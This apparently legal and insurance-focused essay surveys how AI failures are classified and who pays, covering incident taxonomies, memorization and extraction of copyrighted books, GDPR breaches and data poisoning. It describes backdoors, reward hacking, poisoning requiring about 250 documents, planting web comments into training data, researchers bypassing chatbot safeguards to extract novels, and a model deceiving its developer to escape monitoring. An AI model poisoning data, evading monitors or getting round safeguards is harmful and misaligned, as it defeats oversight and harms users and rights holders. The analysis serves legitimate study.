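Firms draft indemnity clauses and terms of use that classify failures in ways that suit them. Researchers, standards bodies and regulators have built their own categories to count failures, trace their causes or decide which ones a firm must report. Judges and insurers don't have to follow these taxonomies, but underwriters and expert witnesses can borrow from them. Leung and colleagues also borrowed from them in their survey of AI insurance.

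### Taxonomies of causes

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) is a taxonomy for lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers. The team, from Microsoft and Harvard, had noticed that developers and lawyers tended to think of every machine learning failure as a familiar kind of attack, such as data theft. The taxonomy separates intentional failures, which an adversary causes, from unintended ones, in which a system produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe". For each of the eleven intentional failures, it also records whether the attacker violates the traditional technical notion of access or authorization.

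| Intentional failure | What the attacker does | Violates traditional access? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input slightly to get a chosen answer | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the data a model learns from | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features of the training data through careful queries | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | No |
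| Model stealing | Rebuilds a model from its answers | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes a system do a task its maker never intended | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Fools a system with an object, such as patterned glasses | No |
| Malicious provider | Supplies a model and extracts the customer's training data from it | Yes |
| Supply chain attack | Tampers with a model that others download | Yes |
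| Backdoor | Trains a model to misbehave when it meets a secret signal | Yes |
| Software exploit | Uses an ordinary bug in the software around the model | Yes |

The attackers in the seven "No" rows need no special privileges, because they only send the system inputs, as any user might. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned partly from its conversations on Twitter, so anyone with an account could help corrupt it. Model inversion and membership inference can expose private data without a break-in. In one experiment, researchers reconstructed faces from a recognition model well enough that people picked the right person out of a line-up 95% of the time. An insurer whose policy requires "unauthorized access" could cite these rows to dispute a claim.

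Siva Kumar and colleagues' detailed notes are more tentative than the one-word answers in their column. They write only that "technologically, it feels like" these attackers are not misusing the system, which doesn't settle whether the law agrees. They also qualify the "Yes" rows. When a provider extracts a customer's data or plants a backdoor, they say, the contract between the two may decide whether access was violated. For the tampered download, they ask, without answering, whether the site hosting the model failed in a duty of care, whether American anti-hacking law applies to the tamperer, and whether the unsuspecting developer is liable to its own customers. Their note on the software exploit, the row closest to ordinary hacking, is confusing because they blame a trusted party for abusing its access, although the example is an adversary sending corrupt input.

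The six unintended failures are:

- reward hacking, where a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want
- side effects, where it does damage on the way to its goal
- distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in training
- natural adversarial examples, meaning unaltered inputs that it still gets wrong
- common corruption, such as tilted or blurred images
- incomplete testing, where nobody tried the system in realistic conditions

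Of the six entries, only incomplete testing implies that somebody failed to do something, which makes it close to the legal idea of a defect. The other five could be malfunctions or defects, depending on what a careful maker would have done. Neither list includes a model reciting a patient's record to somebody who was not trying to extract it.

The GMF taxonomy (for "goals, methods and failures") lets coders record doubt, unlike the 2019 list. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and describe it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022). Coders record what a system was for, how its makers built it, and the technical reasons it failed. News reports usually include the goal but seldom the reasons, so coders look up earlier incidents involving similar systems and infer what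 probably happened. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain and "potential" if they are only fairly confident.

Of the GMF labels on the first 41 incidents, 48.68% were "known" and 51.32% were "potential". These figures include labels for goals, so the share of known causes was probably lower. The average incident had 3.78 causes, which makes it hard to single out the cause of a loss. The closest legal parallel to a "potential" label is the malfunction doctrine, but it requires a claimant to deal with the other possible causes, while a GMF coder can just list them.

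The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains a repository of AI risks with a simpler causal taxonomy. It classifies each risk by entity (a human or an AI system), intent (deliberate or not) and timing (before or after deployment). *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three headings for incidents collected from news in several languages. In the Raine case, much of the coding depends on whose account the coder believes. OpenAI blames what Adam did after deployment, and his parents blame the company's earlier instructions to its model. A coder could enter "human" under either account, and that entry would not distinguish the teenager from the company.

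### Taxonomies of harm

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these schemes with others that classify what an incident did to people. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen. Its categories include physical health, financial loss and violations of human rights. MIT's second taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Most domains describe harms or subjects, such as misinformation or privacy and security, but one, malicious actors, describes who acted.

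General liability policies cover bodily injury and property damage as such, so a harm label is useful for an insurance claim, but it gives little help in deciding who was at fault. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore codes both harm and failure for 1,331 reported incidents involving children. One of its examples appears to be the death of Megan Garcia's son, with the harm coded as loss of life and the failure as "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". A defendant would stress "overreliance", because that is something a user does, while Garcia's lawyers would stress "misleading anthropomorphic design".

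Each incident in this study has only one primary failure, the one closest to the harm. At a school near Baltimore, an AI system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure. They noted that nobody had checked the alert before police responded, but their counts leave out contributing failures like this. A jury dividing fault by percentage would want to consider the missing check. The rule may also affect their main finding, that harm to children occurs more often alongside deployment failures, governance failures and misuse than alongside defects in the model. The last thing to go wrong before an injury is usually how people used the system, so a rule that counts the closest failure will tend to attribute the harm to someone other than the developer.

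### Taxonomies of attack techniques

Security specialists classify attacks by how they work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in 2024 and revised it in 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by when in a model's life they occur. MITRE, a non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of tactics and techniques modelled on its widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, points out that ATLAS largely leaves out failures with no attacker, such as unfair decisions or a gradual loss of accuracy. A developer accused of selling a defective model would probably prefer this vocabulary, because every entry involves an attacker.

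*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) offers a more practical scheme, based on interviews with twelve specialists about what a report of an AI security incident should contain. ETSI, a European standards body, has since adopted the scheme as the basis for a reporting standard. It separates a vulnerability from the incidents in which somebody exploits it, since one vulnerability can lead to many incidents. Reporters record where the data, model weights and code came from, who had access to what, which safeguards were in place, and how the actual use differed from the intended one. A claims handler or a court would need these facts to divide a loss between a developer and a deployer. Early reviewers called the form bureaucratic and said it asked for things that reporters might not know or might not want to share outside the company. A firm expecting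 a lawsuit would have particular reason to leave fields blank.

### Do any of them name a responsible party?

The table applies the main schemes to the hospital's leak.

| Scheme | Likely entry for the leak | Party it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Intentional, perhaps "reprogramming" | An adversary |
| GMF | Goal known, technical causes mostly "potential" | None |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Human, intentional, after deployment | A human, without saying which |
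| CSET | Violation of patients' rights, and financial loss | None in the harm categories |
| MIT domains | Privacy and security | None |
| NIST and MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection | An attacker |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Loss of confidentiality, with the attacker's intent, the access rights and the safeguards | Suppliers of the data, model and code, but not the attacker by name |

The databases that use these schemes name companies. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the fields of the AI Incident Database with those of AIAAIC, another public collection. Both recorded the developer and the deployer, although the AI Incident Database called them "alleged". Neither had a standard field for cause or severity. Taxonomies such as GMF can supply a cause, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has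 applied any of them to the entire AI Incident Database. A reader can therefore often learn which firms were involved in an incident, or what may have caused it, without learning which firm was responsible for the cause.

Incident records also contain little information about who paid. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) classifies the reported responses of companies, courts and regulators to 6,893 recorded incidents. In each of three databases, between 12.6% and 15.8% of the records mentioned a financial or market response, a category that includes compensation as well as measures such as removal from an app store. Explicit denial or avoidance appeared in 3.3% to 4.4%. These figures probably miss many responses, since private settlements rarely make the news, and the study did not check whether reported payments were made.

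### Do people choose the same label?

A taxonomy is of little use in a dispute if two careful people would sort the same incident differently. Researchers often measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two coders each put half the incidents in one category and half in another. They would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and by convention a score above 0.80 supports firm conclusions while one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. When coders can attach several labels to an incident, researchers may use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels both coders chose by the number of distinct labels chosen by either.

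The highest scores come from narrow tests. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a written rulebook to sort 156 live-service failures into four root causes, then relabelled 31 of them as a check. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) asked one outside engineer to sort 20 incidents into six classes.

| Source | What people sorted | Test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
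| Bajaj | Failure class | 20 incidents | Kappa 1.00 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root cause | 31 incidents | Kappa 0.89 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses to incidents | 300 records | Kappa 0.76; identical labels for 27% |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of failure | 150 incidents | Alpha 0.67 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Full security report | 5 incidents, three coders | Jaccard 0.71 |

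The scores are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in size, method and number of categories. The 1.00 deserves particular caution because the outside engineer had, as Bajaj discloses, written a paper on a closely related subject, and the two may have shared assumptions that a lawyer or a loss adjuster would not. In two of the 20 cases, a model had invented legal advice or citations. These cases could be classed as model failures by their mechanism or as safety and compliance failures by their consequence. Both coders chose the consequence, though their agreement does not show that the choice was right. Bajaj's classes are meant to show which team should fix a problem, so this choice attributed the failure to the governance around the model rather than to the model itself. In a lawsuit, the same choice would favour the developer over the deployer.

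The study of children's incidents is closer to what an insurer would face, because its coders worked from news reports, court filings and similar public material. Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on the type of failure as provisional. Some of the coders' worst disagreements were over whether a use was improper or malicious. Whether a user was careless or a deliberate attacker can change which insurance policy applies and how a court divides fault.

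Language models could reduce the work of sorting incidents, but results so far are mixed. Bieringer and colleagues found that ChatGPT's agreement with their human coders was only about 0.55. Popchanovska and colleagues found that their model agreed with each annotator more closely than the annotators agreed with each other.

The largest test concerned the OWASP Top 10, a ranking of security risks in applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models sort 6,639 incidents and compared samples with human judgments. The models were right 93% of the time when they chose prompt injection, but only 13% of the time when they chose weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store text for searching), which they often confused with poisoning. When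 they chose exposure of hidden instructions and other hidden context, they were right only 31% of the time, partly because attackers often expose that material to write a better injection. Many of these errors therefore come from incidents that belong under two headings. The same method reproduced only 26% of the labels on a separate set of 46 incidents involving AI agents.

### What "misuse" meant in 133 incidents

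Huwyler sorted 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded between 30 May and 17 November 2025. He classed 81 (61%) as misuse, 36 (27%) as unreliable outputs and seven as supply chain. The misuse category is much wider than misuse by users. It includes prompt injection, jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safeguards), deepfakes, disinformation campaigns, abusive bots and "shadow AI", which usually means staff using AI tools that their employer has not approved. The 61% is therefore not the share of incidents that users caused, though a developer could quote it that way.

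Different parties would pay for those incidents. An outsider who injects instructions into the hospital's chatbot is an attacker, and the hospital and its cyber insurer would probably bear the cost. A fraudster who makes a deepfake is a user, but the victim has no contract with the fraudster or the developer. An employee who pastes client files into an unapproved chatbot has broken the employer's rules, and the employer would normally be liable to the clients. Only some jailbreaks resemble the conduct that OpenAI alleges in Raine. Siva Kumar and colleagues use "misuse" in nearly the opposite way, writing in their detailed notes that someone who merely sends a model crafted queries does not seem to be misusing it.

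The count is also uncertain, because Huwyler reports no check by a second coder and describes the 133 incidents differently in his methods section, as a sample from 2019 to 2025 in which unreliable outputs and biases were the most common failures. The 61% is better evidence of how many reported incidents involve people using AI for bad or unapproved purposes than of who should pay for them.

### Events that firms must report

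A few laws attach duties to a category. Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

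The deadline for a report is two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases.

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorized access to, changes to, or theft of the weights of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) that causes death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The third is a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer has 15 days to tell California's emergency services office about an incident. If the incident puts someone at immediate risk of being killed or badly hurt, the developer has only 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

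*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how few firms these duties reach. The European rules apply to providers and deployers of high-risk systems and to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the Californian rules apply to a handful of frontier developers. Neither set of rules requires the reports to be made public, so an injured person or an insurer may never see them. Both laws specify which firm has to report, but neither definition of a reportable incident depends on who was at fault. The hospital's $3m leak would not be a critical safety incident in California. In Europe it might infringe patients' fundamental rights, but it would have to be reported only if the chatbot counted as a high-risk system.

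None of the definitions includes a rule for how many incidents to count when a failure recurs. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. If an insurance policy applies a retention to each event, the insurer's payout would depend heavily on which of those numbers is used.

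Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions are a problem but that competing taxonomies need not be. A definition determines what a firm must do. If a model deceives its monitors without hurting anyone, its developer may have to report this in California, but the event may fall outside the European definition, which depends mainly on actual harm. Lawmakers eventually have to reconcile such differences, and New York has already dropped its own definition in favour of California's. Taxonomies classify different aspects of an incident, so a database can record the hospital's leak as a prompt injection, a human act and a harm to privacy without contradicting itself.

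This argument works well for databases but not for categories in a contract. A policy with separate limits for a "security failure" and an "AI event" contains a small, legally binding taxonomy. A researcher can file the hospital's leak under both headings, but the insurer and the hospital have to agree which limit applies.

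## Is a model that repeats its training data leaking, copying or malfunctioning?

The hospital's chatbot looked up patients' records in a database and disclosed them. A model can also memorize text from its training data, which means storing it in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model can then repeat the text without searching anything. If the text is a song, its owner will call this copying, and if it is a patient's letter, a regulator may call it a breach. In either case, the developer may call it a bug or blame whoever typed the prompt.

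### How researchers measure memorization

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Most text only improves the model's general grasp of language, but the weights can end up storing a close copy of a passage that appears hundreds of times. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research finding that memorization increases with repetition and model size, so a famous novel is more likely to be memorized than an obscure one.

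Researchers usually test for memorization by extraction, giving the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it produces the next 50 word for word. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, and the length matters because short phrases can match by chance. If a model had never seen a passage but still gave each correct token a probability of one half, it would produce ten correct tokens about once in 1,000 attempts, but 50 only about once in a quadrillion.

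In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured memorization in OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. The model completed 7.54% of ten-token Wikipedia passages it had trained on and 1.84% of comparable passages it had not, so about 24% of the apparent memorization was good guessing. The researchers also found that some book passages had probabilities far enough above guesswork to show that the model had memorized them, but too low for anyone to extract them in practice. At a probability near 10⁻²⁷, a billion attempts a second would produce the passage about once in 30 billion years.

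### Extraction from open and commercial models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested whether 14 models that anyone can download had memorized text from 200 books. Most models had memorized little of most books, but two of Meta's largest Llama models appeared to have memorized most of several books, and some in full.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards that downloadable models lack. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four of these chatbots would reproduce a book when given only its opening. The study used 13 books, 11 of them in copyright in the United States, and counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

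| Model | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? | Share of the book reproduced | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. Most runs on books in copyright yielded 10% or less, and a novel published after the models' training yielded nothing, as expected. The experiments date from August and September 2025, and developers have since replaced these models. The experiments still show that a commercial model could hold nearly all of a novel and that safeguards didn't reliably prevent extraction of the text.

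*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) makes the larger claim that further training on an apparently harmless writing task can lead models to reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled from about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed plot summaries that could give away the book's wording. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. The objection to the 85–90% figure is convincing, and it matters in practice because prospective plaintiffs had asked Cooper about citing the study in court.

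### Copying

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the court found two infringements, one when the model stored the lyrics and another when the chatbot reproduced them. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the judges were convinced the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

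According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the training data and was responsible for the model's design. The court upheld GEMA's claims for damages, information and an order to stop. It rejected a claim that the chatbot had harmed the songwriters' reputations by attributing altered lyrics to them, which Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes as a claim under personality rights.

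The ruling is under appeal. On 31 July 2026 the same court largely sided with GEMA against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Forever Young", which Suno admitted using during development. *KI-Urteil* (2026) notes that this judgment isn't final either.

A week before the GEMA ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, accepted during the trial that it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in Britain. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge rejected this because the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026). Some outputs carried Getty's watermarks, and the judge found limited trade mark infringement.

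The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had seen a model produce the lyrics and inferred that it contained them. The London court based its decision on evidence that the model didn't contain the photographs. A British claimant that could extract its own work from a model, as Ahmed and colleagues extracted novels, would have a better case than Getty, at least if someone had brought the model into the UK.

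That last condition could matter a good deal. Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that even a win for Getty would cover only the downloadable version of the model, because the web version runs on servers abroad and is not imported into Britain. A developer might therefore avoid liability by withdrawing the download.

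### The New York Times and the "hack"

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over their use of its articles, and attached more than 100 pages of outputs that it said reproduced those articles. OpenAI (2024) replied in a blog post that used three labels for the same behaviour. It called regurgitation a "rare bug", described the Times's prompting as "misuse", and said it was making its systems more resistant to "adversarial attacks". The developer would be responsible for a bug, the user for misuse, and the attacker for an attack.

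OpenAI went further in court the next month, claiming that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) reports. In its motion, OpenAI said this person had made tens of thousands of attempts, exploited a bug, broken the terms of use and fed the chatbot parts of the articles. OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). The Times's lawyers replied that the supposed hacking was simply use of OpenAI's products.

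OpenAI had a fair point about the articles in the prompts, since a chatbot can repeat pasted text without having memorized it. But that doesn't explain long passages that went beyond the pasted text. A prompt can't extract an article that isn't in the model, so to the extent that the "hack" worked, it supports the Times's claim that the model had kept its articles.

The case has since turned to how often ordinary users see such text. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million. OpenAI says more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation a week, that rate would produce about 1,200 reproductions a week. The sample may not be typical of the early years. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for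 OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against regurgitation.

As of early November 2026, Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled on fair use, and the amount at stake depends heavily on whether he finds infringement in the training or only in the outputs. American law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The Times and the other publishers are suing over 10.8 million works, so if training infringed all of them, the minimum would be $8.1bn. If only the 24 outputs in the sample infringed, and each involved a different article, the range would be $18,000 to $3.6m. OpenAI disputes that damages should be counted per article, and also disputes the ownership of many of the articles.

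The US government has urged the courts to judge training and outputs separately (Lowenstein Sandler, *US government backs fair use for AI training in OpenAI copyright litigation*). In a brief supporting neither side, the Wikimedia Foundation similarly argued that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Answers that reproduce fetched pages involve no memorization, so the publishers could win over them even if they lose over training.

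The courts may also have to decide who makes the copy when a chatbot repeats an article. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Judge Stein, held that the customer who pressed "record" on a cable company's remote recorder made the copy, not the company. OpenAI could argue that the person who types the prompt likewise makes the copy. The comparison is weak for simple prompts, because the cable customer chose which programme to record, while a chatbot's user may not know that the answer copies anything.

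If the argument that the output is the user's copy succeeded, the publishers would be left to identify and pursue individual users, because they can no longer claim that OpenAI contributed to its users' infringement. They gave up that claim after the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) that it requires an intention that people use the service to infringe. Stein dismissed it for good in August, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports.

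### Breach

Suppose a European hospital trains its own copy of a model on 40,000 discharge letters. A patient asks the chatbot for an example of a discharge letter, and it outputs a real one, with another patient's name and diagnosis. Copyright doesn't protect the facts in a medical record, so the patient whose letter was revealed has to rely on privacy law.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as "a breach of security" that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorized disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorized access to it. On a narrow reading, the hospital's leak doesn't qualify, because nobody got past any protection and the model behaved as it was trained to. The hospital's mistake was training the model on the letters, which may be unlawful but isn't a failure of security.

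The broader reading is better because the definition includes accidental disclosure and the regulation treats keeping data confidential as part of security. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, counts post sent to the wrong customer as a breach, even without an attack. The hospital would therefore need to notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning about the letter, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk, and would probably have to tell the patient too.

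A breach doesn't automatically make the hospital liable. In a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's top court held that a disclosure does not by itself prove inadequate security, but that the organization in charge of the data must prove its precautions were appropriate. A hospital that never tested its model for memorization would find that hard to prove.

The breach could date from training, from the model's release or from the recited letter. The Board's Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, helps with the first two because it addresses whether a model itself contains personal data. The Board decided that this depends on the model, whereas Hamburg's privacy regulator had argued that language models don't store any. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it, and the chance of obtaining it through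 queries, "intentionally or not", are both insignificant, taking into account the means people are reasonably likely to use. The model would fail this test if the letter came out as easily as *Harry Potter* came out of Gemini, but not if the letter's probability were near 10⁻²⁷.

If the hospital's model fails the test, the three possible dates lead to different results.

- **Training.** The hospital already held the letters, so training disclosed them to nobody. It may have been unlawful processing, but it was a breach only if the hospital sent the letters to an outside firm without authority.
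- **Release.** If the hospital published the weights for anyone to download, it gave the letters to strangers in a form they could extract. This is a strong case for a breach even before anyone does so. If the model stays on the hospital's servers, release discloses much less.
- **Output.** Another patient reads the letter. This is the clearest case.

The date of the breach can decide whether an insurer pays. Many cyber policies exclude wrongful acts before a "retroactive date", often the day the customer first bought cover. If the hospital trained the model in 2024, bought its first policy in 2025 and leaked the letter in 2026, an insurer has a reason to argue that the breach happened during training. Many policies also exclude claims over the unlawful collection of data, which gives the insurer a second reason to focus on how the letters got into the model.

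The Opinion also affects hospitals that buy a model from someone else. The Board expects a deployer to check, as far as is appropriate, whether the developer trained the model lawfully. A deployer that skips this check may be held responsible for personal data it did not collect.

### Who pays under each label

| Label | Cover it may reach | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copying by the developer | The developer's tech E&O or media liability policy, or an AI policy that names infringement | The developer, with a deployer that publishes the text also exposed |
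| Copying by the user | The user's own liability policy, if there is one | The user in law; often the owner of the work in practice |
| Malfunction | A performance guarantee, or tech E&O if a customer sues the developer | The deployer, or the victim if nobody owes compensation |
| Misuse | Usually none | The user, if a court accepts the label |
| Breach | The deployer's cyber policy | The insurer above the retention, and the deployer below it |

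General liability policies offer little coverage to a developer accused of copying, because the standard form covers copyright infringement only in the policyholder's advertisements. A deployer that leaks personal data could still rely on the older "publication" rulings if its policy has no generative AI exclusion.

Calling regurgitation a "bug" may help a developer more with its insurer than in court. Copyright infringement doesn't require intent, so an accident is no defence, although it can reduce the damages. Insurers readily distinguish accidents from deliberate acts. A company whose filter failed to block an article therefore has a much better claim than one that copied millions of articles on purpose, which will have trouble presenting the cost as an error. A developer that guaranteed a low rate of regurgitation could also owe its customers money, even if no court found infringement.

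Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI* warns that copyright owners can also seek injunctions and damages from businesses that use AI tools. A vendor's indemnity may cover those damages if the business has met the indemnity's conditions.

### Does it matter who was asking?

A model that reproduces training text has kept that text, whether the prompt was an ordinary question or a deliberate attempt at extraction. The two cases therefore belong in the same category when the issue is whether a model contains a work. A researcher's successful extraction is also evidence that an accidental leak is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often leaks happen. Ahmed and colleagues show what a determined person could extract from four models, which is the kind of evidence a court needs to decide whether a model contains a work. A court measuring lost sales needs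 evidence of what people got from using ChatGPT normally, such as OpenAI's 24 reproductions.

In copyright cases, who pays should depend on whether the text came from ordinary use or deliberate extraction. Someone who supplies the opening of a novel and spends $120 to get the rest could have bought the book for much less, and the author has probably lost little. If that person sells the text, the author should be able to recover damages mainly from them. The Munich court's rule that the developer is liable for what simple prompts produce works well for ordinary users, but the court's reasons don't obviously extend to someone who has worked around a refusal.

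The answer should be different for a patient's letter. The patient loses the same privacy whether a stranger saw the letter by accident or tricked the chatbot into reciting it, and had no say in how the hospital built the system. Suppose a thief extracts 500 letters and each patient's damages are €1,000. The hospital should owe the €500,000 unless it can prove that its precautions were appropriate, and after paying it can pursue the thief for the money. The thief's intent may also help the hospital claim on its insurance, because a policy that covers only a "security failure" is easier to apply when there was an intruder.

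Telling the two apart requires a record of what people typed. In its *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (July 2026), The New York Times asked the court to penalize OpenAI for failing to preserve its output logs. The Times wants the judge to find that those logs contained, or would have shown, substantial regurgitation, and to bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise.

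## Is a poisoned model the victim of an attack or a defective product?

A developer chooses to train a model on novels or patients' letters, but poisoning adds material the developer never chose. An attacker plants data or components in the supply chain, and the model later behaves wrongly, often only when it receives a secret signal. The failure seems to be an attack because a criminal caused it, but the flaw is already in the model when the hospital buys it, like a crack in a new bottle, and lawyers normally call that a defect.

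### How the poison gets in

Language models learn mostly from web pages collected by crawlers (programs that copy pages in bulk), and strangers can write on many of those pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. Website owners decide whether strangers can post, and 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments. The software that extracts text from copied pages kept 72% of the planted comments. The developer's filters, which remove low-quality pages, then let 5.5% of those through. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, or one page in 750.

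The researchers only simulated the comments. A real attacker could post them like any other commenter, without access to the developer's systems. That is why Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded that poisoning does not violate traditional access rules.

An attacker can also poison the deployer's own data, such as the records the hospital uses to fine-tune a model (train it further) or the database its chatbot searches. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes research in which attacks often succeeded with very few planted database entries. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which poisoning 8% of a medical dataset changed the recommended dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, by 75% for half the patients. A hacker who plants such data has gained unauthorized access, but an employee with permission to edit the records has not.

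Finally, an attacker can break into a supplier's systems and publish a tampered version of the model or of the software that runs it. This does involve unauthorized access, but to the supplier's systems. The hospital installs the tampered version itself, as an update.

| Where the poison enters | Who held the controls | Unauthorized access? |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Website owners, crawler operators and the developer | Usually none |
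| The deployer's own data | The deployer | Only if the poisoner lacked permission |
| A tampered model or software package | The supplier, and the deployer that installed it | Yes, at the supplier |

### How little poison is enough

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which implied that larger models were safer because an attacker would have to plant more. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models with between 600m and 13bn weights, using poisoned documents that taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 documents worked at every size, but 100 were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest,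 so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. In fine-tuning, too, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

At Graf and colleagues' rate, landing 250 documents would take comments on roughly 190,000 pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

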